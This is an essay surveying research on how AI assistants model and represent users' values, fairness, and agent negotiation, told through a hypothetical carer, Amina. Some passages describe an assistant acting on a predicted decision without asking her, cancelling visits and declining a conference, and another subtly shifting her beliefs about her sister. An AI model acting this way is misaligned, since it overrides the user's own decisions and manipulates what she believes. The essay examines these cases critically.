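People often chose to play the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize when asked the lowest price at which they would sell each. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

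A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize, since both are in dollars, and don't adjust enough for the low chance of winning. The chance of winning matters more to them when they choose. Neither question is obviously the right one to ask, so it's unclear which answer is mistaken.

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate the idea that people often settle their preferences only by choosing. One umpire calls pitches as they are and another calls them as he sees them. The third, who represents this idea, says that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

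Amina's assistant could ask which arrangement she wants for her father, or how much more she would pay each month to keep him at home. The first question might make her think of her duty and the second of her bank balance. With enough data, the assistant could learn to predict both answers, so it would still be capturing facts about her. But there may be no further fact about which answer reflects what she really wants. In that case, the assistant would partly determine her answer by choosing which question to ask.

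Amina wants her father to be free of pain without having to be asked, so not everything she values is constructed when she chooses. Construction probably matters most when a choice is unfamiliar and several important considerations conflict, as is often the case with decisions about a parent's care.

Some of a person's values may also take shape through their choices. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) doubt that it always makes sense to talk of "true" moral values that exist before a person's decisions. They describe an environmentalist who has to decide whether to fly home to a distant family. This person cares about both the climate and the family, and may discover which matters more to them only by making choices like this one, which also shape the answer.

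### Values a person doesn't have yet

Other choices change people through what happens afterwards. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people deciding whether to have a first child can't know what being a parent will be like for them, so they can't judge in advance how good it would be. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about, which leaves no obvious way to decide whether their earlier or later preferences should count.

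Looking after her father at home might be like this for Amina. Today she would hate to give up her job. After a year of caring for him, she might hardly miss it, or she might resent losing it more than she can now imagine. Her assistant could collect accounts from a thousand other carers, but all its evidence about Amina herself would come from before the change.

*Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) points out that Paul concludes only that such choices can't be rational if people are supposed to make them in what Paul regards as the culturally standard way. Paul suggests that prospective parents should instead ask whether they want to discover what having a child is like. People can put a value on that discovery without knowing how it will turn out.

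Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, replies that experiences of the kind Paul describes are very rare, because people can know beforehand what most experiences are like. Amina has probably nursed her father through a bad flu and has some idea of what a year of caring for him would involve. The reply seems fair about how the days would feel, but it is less reassuring about what she would come to value, which a week of nursing him wouldn't have shown her.

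People can also set out to acquire a value. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music for its own sake. She doesn't love it yet, so she may need to promise herself a treat for staying awake through a symphony. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning they anticipate a value she can't yet fully grasp. The student knows she doesn't yet understand music well, and she acts on the assumption that there is more to appreciate.

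A user model could easily get such a person wrong. Suppose Amina wants to learn to value prayer and has started going to a weekly prayer group, which she finds dull. Her assistant might notice that she is often late and suggest dropping the group, which would suit what she enjoys now but not what she is trying to do. Adding "values prayer" to her profile wouldn't fix the mistake, because she might say that she doesn't value it properly yet. The assistant also couldn't treat her future love of prayer as already hers, because she may give up or never come to love it.

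### Making a commitment

In Paul's account, an experience that follows a choice transforms the person, while Chang argues that the choice itself can do so. Her example is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to become a volunteer doctor in a war zone. The surgeon may become a different sort of person by making that choice, before she experiences her new life.

Chang thinks choosing can settle what you value when two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. You can then commit to one of them by putting yourself behind something about it. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports an example from a talk Chang gave in February 2025. Harry, Tom and Dick are on a par as partners, but committing to Harry can make him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you instead drift into a life with Harry, choosing to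 be with him without standing behind the choice, he remains on a par with the others.

Amina might commit to being the person who looks after her father. On Chang's view, that commitment would give her a new reason to take him in, and a promotion in another city would look less attractive to her. Or she might drift into the same arrangement because the spare room is empty and nobody has organised anything else. She would buy the same bed and hire the same weekend carer in either case, but her reasons would differ when the promotion came up.

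Critics worry that this makes reasons too easy to create, since nobody can give themselves a reason to jump off a cliff just by choosing to jump. Chang accepts this, but says that commitments can create reasons that settle a choice only when a person's other reasons leave the options on a par, which they don't in the cliff case.

Chang's proposal for AI design, the Parity Framework, builds on this account. An ordinary system that compares two options can report that one is better or that they are equal. Chang's system could also report a hard choice and pass it to a human. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes early versions of the computational model. In one version, for recruitment, the system reports a hard choice and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. The committee's answer changes how the system handles later cases. Another is a prototype app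 that helps people with their own hard choices by going through the values at stake and asking what they might commit to. The project was planned to last a year and used simplified "toy" models, so it hasn't shown that the approach works in everyday life.

The proposal rules out some apparently neutral ways for a machine to make a decision. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* allows a machine to toss a coin when options can't be compared at all, but never when they are on a par. Choosing sensibly for the user isn't enough either. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares a machine that does this to well-meaning parents who decide that their child should become a doctor and whom the child should marry. Those choices may be good, but a child who always went along with them would become the person the parents wanted.

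A system has to recognise a hard choice before it can hand it over to the user. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents that optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to recognise one. An assistant based on a language model can use other evidence, such as messages in which Amina keeps changing her mind for good reasons on both sides. But she might also keep changing her mind because she hasn't looked up the fees, in which case she needs information more than a commitment.

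### Could the assistant forecast the commitment?

Chang accepts that machines may be able to predict commitments. An assistant that knew Amina well enough might work out which way she would commit and make the arrangements without asking her, but Chang denies that its prediction could replace her commitment.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) helps explain why. Moran points out that people don't usually find out what they believe by studying themselves. If someone asks Amina whether she thinks a care home is safe, she answers by considering its staff and inspection reports and deciding whether it is safe. The same is true of what she intends to do. Another person can treat what Amina will do as a question of fact, but she normally answers it by deciding what to do.

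She can look at herself from the outside, but she still has to decide. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and is now standing near the tables. If he treats his resolution as evidence about himself, he may wonder how reliable it is, given his record. But he didn't make the resolution as a forecast, and it keeps him from gambling only as long as he still stands by it.

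Suppose Amina's assistant predicts with 99% confidence that she would commit to looking after her father. If she reads this and still doesn't know what to do, checking how accurate the assistant has been won't settle the matter. She could go along with the prediction, but that would itself be a decision. Reading the prediction might also make her more likely to commit, especially if she is tired and wants someone else to decide.

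Suppose the assistant doesn't tell her. It orders a hospital bed, cancels her visit to a care home and turns down a conference in March. The forecast may have been correct, in that she would have made the commitment if asked. But she hasn't made it, so if the assistant plans her life as though family comes before work, it is using priorities she doesn't have. Cheng reports Chang's conclusion that human and machine values differ in this way when the human doesn't commit.

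A commitment also has ordinary psychological and social effects, so the argument doesn't depend on whether an act of will can create a reason, which sceptics may doubt. Amina would make plans around her commitment, explain it to her sister, be answerable for it and perhaps feel less regret about the job. An assistant that correctly predicted her commitment couldn't make it for her, just as a registrar who was certain that a couple would marry on Saturday couldn't marry them on Friday in their absence.

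None of this is much of an objection to prediction in small matters. Chang counts choosing between cereal and a doughnut for breakfast as a possible hard choice, but most people would happily let an assistant guess. A prediction isn't enough when it matters to the person, or to somebody else, that she made the decision herself.

### Which Amina should an adviser follow?

An assistant could leave the decision to Amina and still advise her, but it would have to choose which version of her to advise. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "chase the horizon" by adjusting to the values and aspirations the user holds now, or "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user started with.

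Lang imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of who they are and one of who they hope to become. It gives the advice most likely to bring them closer to that ideal. Because the user chooses the ideal, this avoids one problem with the ideal advisers of the last section. But people's ideals can be vague, romantic or contradictory, and they change.

If Amina once wanted to visit her father every Sunday but has missed three in a row, she may be exhausted and ashamed of missing them, or she may have decided that her sister should take a turn. An assistant that infers her values from her latest behavior might approve of a lapse she regrets, while one that holds her to her earlier values might nag her about a promise she has good reason to revise.

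Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out the mismatch and works through it with the user. The adviser should notice changes in her aspirations but not accept a radical change without an equally serious justification, such as a transformative experience. This gives it more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for her. Lang says it would have to be competent in every area of philosophy to do this well.

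Asking for a justification seems right when Amina announces at midnight that she never wants to see her father again, but it is harder to defend when her values have shifted slowly over ten years. She may have no event or argument to offer, and it would be odd for her assistant to hold her to her old values until she found one. A conversation about a change can also help cause or prevent it. In Blair and colleagues' study, for example, a question about litter gave people something new to care about.

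Still, a personalised adviser could do things a general one can't. Lang points out that somebody who isn't already a utilitarian or a Calvinist has little reason to take advice from a machine that is. An adviser that knows Amina could remind her of her commitments and why she made them. It could also help her see whether she faces a hard choice or just lacks information.

Giubilini and colleagues argue that iSAGE, a hypothetical AI adviser, would improve people's self-knowledge. iSAGE would be a language model trained on material the user selects, such as messages, reflections on ethical questions and perhaps records of behaviour. It would infer the user's values and show how they had shifted over time. People learn about themselves partly by introspection, but also by drawing conclusions from what they have done, and friends sometimes notice patterns they miss.

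Amina might be surprised to learn that in four years she has never put a work trip ahead of a hospital appointment. An assistant could find this useful pattern in her calendar more easily than she could remember it. Its meaning is less certain because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, we can't tell from behaviour alone which choices were mistakes. Even after learning of the pattern, Amina can still ask whether to continue it.

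### Can learning from the past hold people back?

An adviser anchored to old values might also slow changes in the values of the person it advises. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026) models this risk mathematically. In its simulations, 1,000 people each have a personal assistant. Three things can change: the person's values (*V*), the assistant's model of those values (*M*), and the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions (*E*). A person's welfare falls as *V* gets further from *E*. When the person delegates a task, the assistant acts on *M*, so welfare also depends on the distance between *M* and *E*.

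For one person and one assistant, leaving out friends and random experiments, the changes at each step are:

change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

The person learns from experience at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its model at rate λ. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it sets how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards *M*, an average of their past values that gives more weight to recent ones.

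If *E* moves steadily in one direction, the person ends up following it at a constant distance. Measured in steps of social change, that distance is (α + λ) / (λ*w*). With the paper's usual learning rate of *w* = 0.05, this gives:

| Assistant's influence α | Assistant's updating rate λ | Steps the person is behind | Steps the assistant's model is behind the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
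| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |

The paper's main theorem is that the total error always rises with α under steady change. The total is a weighted average of the person's squared distance from *E* and the assistant's, and both distances grow with α. The weights depend on how often the person uses the assistant, which α doesn't affect, so the total rises too.

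People might not notice, because they use the assistant more when it matches their values, and the mismatch in the last column is 10 steps whether the assistant's influence is zero or strong. Somebody 120 steps behind would therefore trust it as much as somebody 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In a simulation of a sudden, extreme social change, people under weak influence recovered quickly. Those under strong influence stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

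The remedy is to let the assistant adapt. Its influence should weaken when the person is far from *E* and return when they have caught up. Its model, *M*, should also update faster during the change. Otherwise, *M* stays near the old values and pulls the person back toward them when the influence returns.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but it depends heavily on some of them. In this model, influence has a downside and no benefit when society is changing, so less of it is bound to be better. If *E* stays fixed, the assistant's model eventually comes to match the person and the pull disappears. The equations also leave out lapses, so they make chasing the horizon look better than it would be for someone who often acts against her own values. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that very fast updating could make a real system swing back and forth.

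It is also unclear what *E* would be for Amina. If most families around her began to use care homes, her sense of duty could count as a failure to adapt under the model. The paper says it makes no ethical claims of this kind, and that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral necessity. But its remedy depends on the distance between *V* and *E*, so an assistant that used it would need to know which values suit the times better than Amina's. That would make it a trustee with unusually wide powers. The assistant would not need this knowledge to update its model of her more quickly when she says she has changed.

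### Beliefs that come from the assistant

The influence in the model is an assumption, but there is evidence that AI can change people's minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another study, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The second change was presumably for the better, so influence isn't always harmful, but an assistant can still alter the beliefs it is supposed to represent.

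*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how this might happen without any attempt to persuade. A person offloads a belief when they adopt it because of what the AI told them, act on it, and keep relying on it. The paper distinguishes this from delegating research while keeping the final judgement. In its example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and comes to be seen as posh, although a cheaper shop would have suited their own beliefs and their friends better.

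The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this occurs. In its other example, which is closer to Amina's situation, a user asks a chatbot for help wording a message to their partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner has been inconsiderate. The user starts an argument on that basis and gradually comes to see the partner as disrespectful. Because beliefs are connected, a belief taken from a chatbot can change others.

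The same could happen if Amina asks for help with a message to her sister about missed visits. The assistant might remark that her sister seems unreliable. Amina writes a colder message than she had planned, her sister visits less, and a month later Amina says that her sister can't be counted on. The assistant saves this as Amina's belief and plans her father's care without her sister.

Every entry in its memory would be accurate, and the assistant would score well on a test of predicting Amina's answers. But its predictions would be accurate partly because Amina had moved towards the model. To detect this, a researcher would need to know what she thought before the assistant commented, or what similar people came to think without its help, because the assistant's record might show only what she said.

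## Are some people represented worse than others, and is that unfair?

If an assistant can draw people towards its model of them, the people it models badly have more to lose than those it models well, and they probably aren't a random sample of its users.

### Leaning on the average

An assistant that knows little about Amina has to start from the average view, then adjust for what it knows about her. Suppose it moves its estimate 20% of the way from the average view to each person's actual view. If her neighbour's view is 5 points from the average, the assistant misjudges the neighbour by 4 points. If Amina's view is 40 points from the average, the same rule misjudges her by 32 points, an error eight times as large.

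This caution is often good statistics. Suppose people's views have a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two-thirds of people are within 15 points of the average. The assistant has one remark from each user, which is an unreliable guide to the user's view, with a typical error of 30 points. The adjustment that gives the lowest average squared error is then:

15² / (15² + 30²) = 0.2

The alternative is to take each remark at face value. The table compares the two approaches. The errors in the last column are slightly larger than 4 and 32 because they include some of the remark's noise.

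| Typical error, in points | Remark at face value | 20% adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, 5 points from the average | 30 | 7 |
| Amina, 40 points from the average | 30 | 33 |
| All users together | 30 | 13 |

If views follow a bell curve, the cautious assistant is more accurate for nearly 99% of people, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy will choose it. Amina is one of the few people for whom it is less accurate. Giving the assistant better evidence would help her far more than either rule would. With nine independent remarks of the same quality, the best adjustment rises to 69% and her typical error falls to 14.

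### Four ways to be hard to represent

People can be hard to represent because their opinions are unusual, but also because they have written little about them. A blogger with very strange opinions may have published a million words explaining them, which gives an assistant more information than it has about a man with ordinary opinions who has never written them down.

| Difficulty | How it might affect Amina | Evidence that models do worse |
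|---|---|---|
| Her values are unusual | The assistant assumes she would accept what most daughters accept | Direct |
| Her values are hard to put into words | She is sure a care home is wrong for her father but can't say why | Indirect |
| She has left little recorded data | She discusses her father only by phone or in person | Indirect |
| Her values don't reduce to separate preferences | Her view of a home depends on her faith, her sister and her father's mood together | Inferred from theory |

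He, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide some of the direct evidence in *PERSONAJUDGE*. In their study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose one or answered "neutral". Some judged which reply was more helpful, others which was less harmful, and ten did both. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. Language models were given one to eight of a person's judgements, sometimes with the explanations, and predicted that person's other judgements.

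| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |
| Model with no examples from the person | 45% | 50% |
| Model with examples, averaged over people | 48% | 51% |
| Least predictable person | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| Most predictable person | 56.5% | 65.5% |

Accuracy was lower for people who often disagreed with the other annotators, with correlations of −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness. The models were right on 36% to 37% of the items where someone disagreed with the majority, which made up roughly a fifth of the total. Always predicting the majority would have got none of these right, and picking at random would have got a third right.

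The models did learn something about individuals, since they did three to four percentage points better with a person's own examples than with somebody else's. But they didn't reliably beat always predicting that person's most common answer. The models that He and colleagues used were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also didn't ask anyone the same questions twice, so some of the people who were hardest to predict may just have given inconsistent answers.

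For the ten people who did both tasks, accuracy on one was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the other (0.18). Ten people is too few to be sure, but the people whom models get wrong may differ from task to task. Amina, for example, might have unusual views about care homes but typical ones about holidays.

*PrivacySIM* (2026) tested more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on people's privacy choices. When the models had no information about a person, they predicted what an average user would choose and did poorly on people who were more restrictive than average. Accuracy was also much lower for healthcare consultations than for ordinary chatbots. Sharing too much is hard to undo. If Amina's assistant assumes she is an average user and sends her father's medical history to six care agencies, correcting the assistant later won't get the history back.

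Simulated people also resemble one another too closely. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares how much one person's behaviour varies over time with how much people differ from each other. Among real users, the variation within a person was about 29% of the variation between people. Among users simulated by language models, it was 70% to 87%, so they were much harder to tell apart.

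The evidence about people who struggle to explain themselves is less direct. In He and colleagues' study, adding people's spoken explanations raised accuracy from 49% to 51% on harmlessness and from 50% to 54% on helpfulness. People who can't give such explanations would presumably miss this improvement, but the study didn't compare articulate and inarticulate people. Accuracy on helpfulness was much lower for people who often answered "neutral" (a correlation of −0.89). They may have been unable to say what they preferred, or they may have had no preference.

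Giving the model eight examples instead of one also raised accuracy on harmlessness, from 44% to 50%, with most of the gain coming from the first four. This compares smaller and larger amounts of data about the same person, but people who leave few records may also differ from others in other ways. A thin record can also mislead. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (Milano and Prunkl, 2025) discusses an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' spending to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care and so spent less, and the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. Amina's assistant could similarly take her silence about prayer as a sign that it doesn't matter to her.

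It follows from the arguments about holism that models will serve people worse if their values depend on each other in ways that separate preferences can't capture. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested such people. The megastudy's gaps by income and education are a separate issue, and they had mostly disappeared in Park and colleagues' later study.

### When does a worse model mean a worse deal?

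An inaccurate prediction does no harm if it still leads to the right decision. Suppose a care agency offers £50 a week off its fee to families who will accept whichever carer is free that day. The average family would give up having a regular carer for £30 a week, so an assistant that treated every family as average would accept the offer. That would be right for the neighbour, who would want £35, but wrong for Amina, who would want £120 because her father is frightened of strangers.

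An assistant that moves 20% of the way from the average to each person's true price estimates the neighbour's price at £31 and Amina's at £48, so it accepts the discount for both. The neighbour is £15 a week better off, but Amina has given up something worth £120 to her for £50. If the agency had offered £40, the assistant would have refused on Amina's behalf, and the same misjudgement would have done her no harm. A more skilful negotiator might have raised the discount to £60, but Amina would still have lost by the deal.

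Researchers have mostly studied how well the assistant negotiates. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses, with each model acting as both buyer and seller. Compared with deals in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, represented both sides, buyers represented by weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more, and sellers represented by weaker models earned about 7% to 14% less. The small model Qwen2.5-7B also exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Such breaches happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so they would mostly hurt people who couldn't afford to overspend.

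In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their AI agents then traded real goods without consulting them. In two of the four parallel runs of the market, each person had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or on the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

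Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, giving Opus's 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. They may have overlooked the worse prices, or Haiku may have happened to buy things they liked more, a benefit that the price gap doesn't measure.

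In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra looked at users' skill instead. They asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 for it elsewhere and the buyer could find another for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. Everyone had the same goal, because their bonus depended on how much of that $4,000 their agents won. The wording of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in outcomes, while better models made little difference. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and report that results were, if anything, more unequal than when people bargained directly.

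This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after accounting for people's asking prices. But Imas and colleagues asked for a full bargaining plan, which is much more than a request for a tough style.

Zhu and colleagues varied the agent's ability, as did Anthropic, and Imas and colleagues varied the user's instructions. None of them varied how well an agent knew what its user valued, so their results don't show that agents get worse deals when they know less about this, although the example of the regular carer suggests that they would. One accident in Anthropic's trial comes closer to showing it. An agent judged a man's taste perfectly but bought him a snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had it.

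Knowing more about a user can even do harm. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buying agents with larger budgets bargained less hard and got smaller discounts. Part of the difference arose because a small budget rules out expensive deals. But some agents also told the seller what they could spend, and the seller then raised the price towards that figure. An assistant that has read Amina's bank statements needs to judge when to keep that information private.

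Being represented by an AI may itself put people at a disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in groups of three, where any two players could agree on how to divide 12 points. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less. Telling the others that the AI was acting on behalf of a human made little difference. The players labelled as AI were as capable as anyone else, so even an assistant that represented Amina perfectly might get her a worse offer than she would get by ringing up herself. People who can't easily ring up themselves would have to accept any worse offer that resulted.

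*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes such gaps more broadly, as inequalities in whether people have agents at all, how good those agents are and how many each person can run. It adds that people with fewer alternatives will probably depend more on their agents, so failures will hurt them more. The paper defines an agent's quality by its intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. The definition should probably also include how well the agent knows the person, because two people can pay for the same subscription and get very different representation from it.

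### What would be fair?

An assistant can meet an obvious standard of fairness, equal accuracy about everyone, by becoming less accurate overall. In the example with the noisy remarks, taking every remark at face value does this. It raises the typical error across all users from 13 points to 30, while reducing Amina's by only 3. Hardly anyone would think that fairer, including Amina, who gains almost nothing.

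Equal accuracy between groups is easier to defend, and a large gap in accuracy between religious and secular users would be a good reason to look for a fault. But an assistant could be equally accurate for both groups and still misjudge Amina badly, if it was right about most religious people and she was unlike them. Equal accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although a mistake about her taste in music matters much less than one about who washes her father.

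A guaranteed minimum avoids the levelling down, because accuracy could differ between people as long as nobody fell below the minimum. That minimum could be higher for more serious decisions. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, supports something like this. He argues that when egalitarian norms apply to an AI system, its designers must pay particular attention to how it affects the worst-off. Whether those norms apply to a private assistant depends on what people need it for. If it misjudges Amina's taste in coats, she can send the coat back. But if the council redesigns its care funding so that only people with a good assistant can apply successfully, having a bad one seems to become a matter of justice.

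Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy has problems too. No assistant can promise to predict someone who hasn't made up her mind, and an assistant with one remark from Amina may not detect that its accuracy for her is below the minimum. It would be more practical to guarantee what the assistant does when it is unsure, for instance that it won't sign a contract for her father's care based on a guess.

Another possibility is to give everyone the same controls for correcting the model. The developer then wouldn't have to know in advance who is unusual. But the same controls don't give everyone the same power. Imas and colleagues let all their participants test and rewrite their instructions as often as they liked, and the outcomes still differed widely. People also have to notice an error before they can correct it, which Anthropic's participants mostly failed to do. And Amina has more to correct than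 her neighbour does, so she would have to spend more time on it.

All these standards compare one user with another. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, instead consider everyone an AI system affects. They object to defining alignment as following people's intentions, or as being helpful, honest and harmless, because neither definition adequately addresses the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They propose that in a society where people disagree about what is valuable, AI should follow principles that come from a fair process. On this view, an assistant could represent Amina perfectly and still act unfairly, for example by bargaining a desperate carer down to a wage nobody could live on. Her father also has a claim to be considered, since he would have to put up with a different stranger every morning.

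*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions. Suppose a developer can fix one weakness in its assistant each month. If it always chooses the one that affects the most users, it may never fix those that affect only a few, however badly those few are misrepresented. A lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims would eventually reach them.

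The claims approach gives the best explanation of why unequal accuracy can be unfair, which is that the people it harms could reasonably object. It is less useful for deciding how much inequality to accept, because it leaves that decision to a process such as public consultation. That process might repeat the original problem. Someone who can't explain even to a patient assistant why a care home would be wrong for her may do no better at a consultation, where people with unusual views are also easy to outvote. A guaranteed minimum level of accuracy could protect her while people debate the principles.

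### When the words don't exist yet

Sometimes people struggle to explain themselves because their society has no words for their experience. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. In her best-known example, Carmita Wood was sexually harassed before anyone had a name for it, so she couldn't fully make sense of what had happened to her or explain it to others. Fricker counts this gap as an injustice rather than bad luck because women had little influence over the shared vocabulary. The philosopher José Medina describes a related case, in which people dismiss someone as unintelligible because of how she expresses herself.

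An assistant could add to this by translating what people say into categories that don't fit. If Amina says that her father "must not be handed over", her assistant might record a concern about the quality of care, because that is what worries most people who object to care homes. She may find nothing exactly false in the summary but still feel that it leaves out what she meant.

For Fricker, misjudging somebody is a hermeneutical injustice only if the difficulty in understanding them comes from the marginalisation of a group they belong to. Amina's case may qualify if hers is a minority faith with little influence over how people talk about old age, but a man whose values are merely eccentric would not. Clanchy (2023) objects in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* that this requirement can't properly account for Fricker's own example from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a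 man can't get others to understand that someone is stalking him. If Clanchy is right, the eccentric man may also have a complaint. Either way, the developer has the same reason to find out what he meant.

Milano and Prunkl argue that personalisation can create new gaps of this kind by isolating people. Wood came to understand her experience after she spoke to Lin Farley, who had been discussing similar experiences with her students at Cornell. They found the name by comparing what had happened to them. But if an algorithm shows one woman only advertisements for low-paid jobs, she may not know what other people see, and so be unable to compare her experience with theirs.

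Anthropic's trial illustrates the problem, although that wasn't its purpose. Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby for $35 and Opus sold the same ruby for $65, but the difference was visible only because the company had run the market four times. In an ordinary market, the seller would have received $35 and had no reason to complain. Personal assistants make comparison especially hard because each one gives its user an account tailored to them. Amina might need to meet other daughters whose assistants keep recording "quality of care" before any of them could identify what was going wrong.

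### Compared with what?

Krier's hope that everyone could have an advocate is appealing partly because most people don't have a wise and patient friend to fill in their forms and argue with their insurers. For them, the realistic alternative to a flawed assistant may be a drop-down menu or twenty minutes with an official who has forty other cases.

A standard form treats everyone who ticks the same boxes alike. In terms of the earlier example, it moves 0% of the way from the average to the person:

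| Error, in points | Standard form | Assistant that moves 20% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, 5 points from the average | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Amina, 40 points from the average | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The assistant still represents Amina much worse than it represents her neighbour, but she gains eight times as much from it. Whether it treats her unfairly depends on whether we compare her with her neighbour or with her own position before she had the assistant. In the simulated market for contractors, free text did better than standard forms, which is some evidence that assistants can do better than forms. But the customers in that market already knew what they wanted, so it is weaker evidence about people who can't explain themselves.

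Some people also do badly when they have to speak up in person. Peyman Shahidi, an economist, says in MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* that people use human intermediaries when the intermediaries cost less than doing the job oneself, know more, or have more experience. AI agents can fill the same role for people who could never afford a broker. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, hope that agents will give ordinary users help that lawyers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy, such as challenging an unfair charge. They argue that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be allowed to use it through an agent, which many websites now forbid.

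Sharp and colleagues suggest that publicly provided agents could fill in forms and pursue benefits that people are entitled to, since this paperwork falls most heavily on people with low incomes. They also expect technical skill to matter less as people learn to give instructions in ordinary language. That may not make results equal, though, because participants in the Toyota bargaining experiment used ordinary language and still differed greatly in what they got. The effects of gender and personality were sometimes the reverse of those in bargaining between people, so the people who do worse with agents may not always be those who do worse now.

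In theory, then, assistants could help inarticulate people most, but nobody has yet shown that they do. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that agents will make it easier to find out what people want, but treats the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. A good test would follow people who struggle with forms and officials, and check whether they were happier with the arrangements an assistant got them than with those they would have got alone.

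The comparison with forms and officials also depends on both remaining available. Today, if Amina's assistant misunderstands her, she can ring the council and try to explain, and the person who answers may hear from her voice that something is wrong. If the council closes the phone line because most people now use assistants, she will have to rely on the assistant that misunderstood her.

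## How can a user check the model, and when should the assistant ask?

Amina's assistant can show her what it has recorded about her and let her correct any misunderstandings. This should catch plain mistakes such as a wrong address. It works less well for values, because people approve vague or flattering descriptions of themselves, so her approval is only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

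### What people accept about themselves

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, to chat for several weeks with a chatbot called Day. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend, and it was not instructed to ask about values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each. In a two-hour interview, they then judged how well AI could extract their values from the chats, embody those values and explain them.

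To test extraction, the researchers showed participants a map of the topics they had discussed, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it was accurate. To test embodiment, a language model answered questions as the participant would, including three that the participant had written. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing what it was based on. These are the average ratings for the questions they wrote themselves:

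| Basis for the answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chats with Day | 4.8 |
| The person's scores on Schwartz's questionnaire | 4.6 |
| Random values | 3.7 |
| Values opposite to the person's | 2.3 |

The chats clearly helped, but the answers based on random values also did rather well. Some participants said these answers were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone.

In a test of explanation, the model filled in Schwartz's questionnaire for each person and gave a reason for every answer. It matched the person's own answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing 4 would also be within a point whenever someone answered 3, 4 or 5. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition, which would be a serious error about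 Amina.

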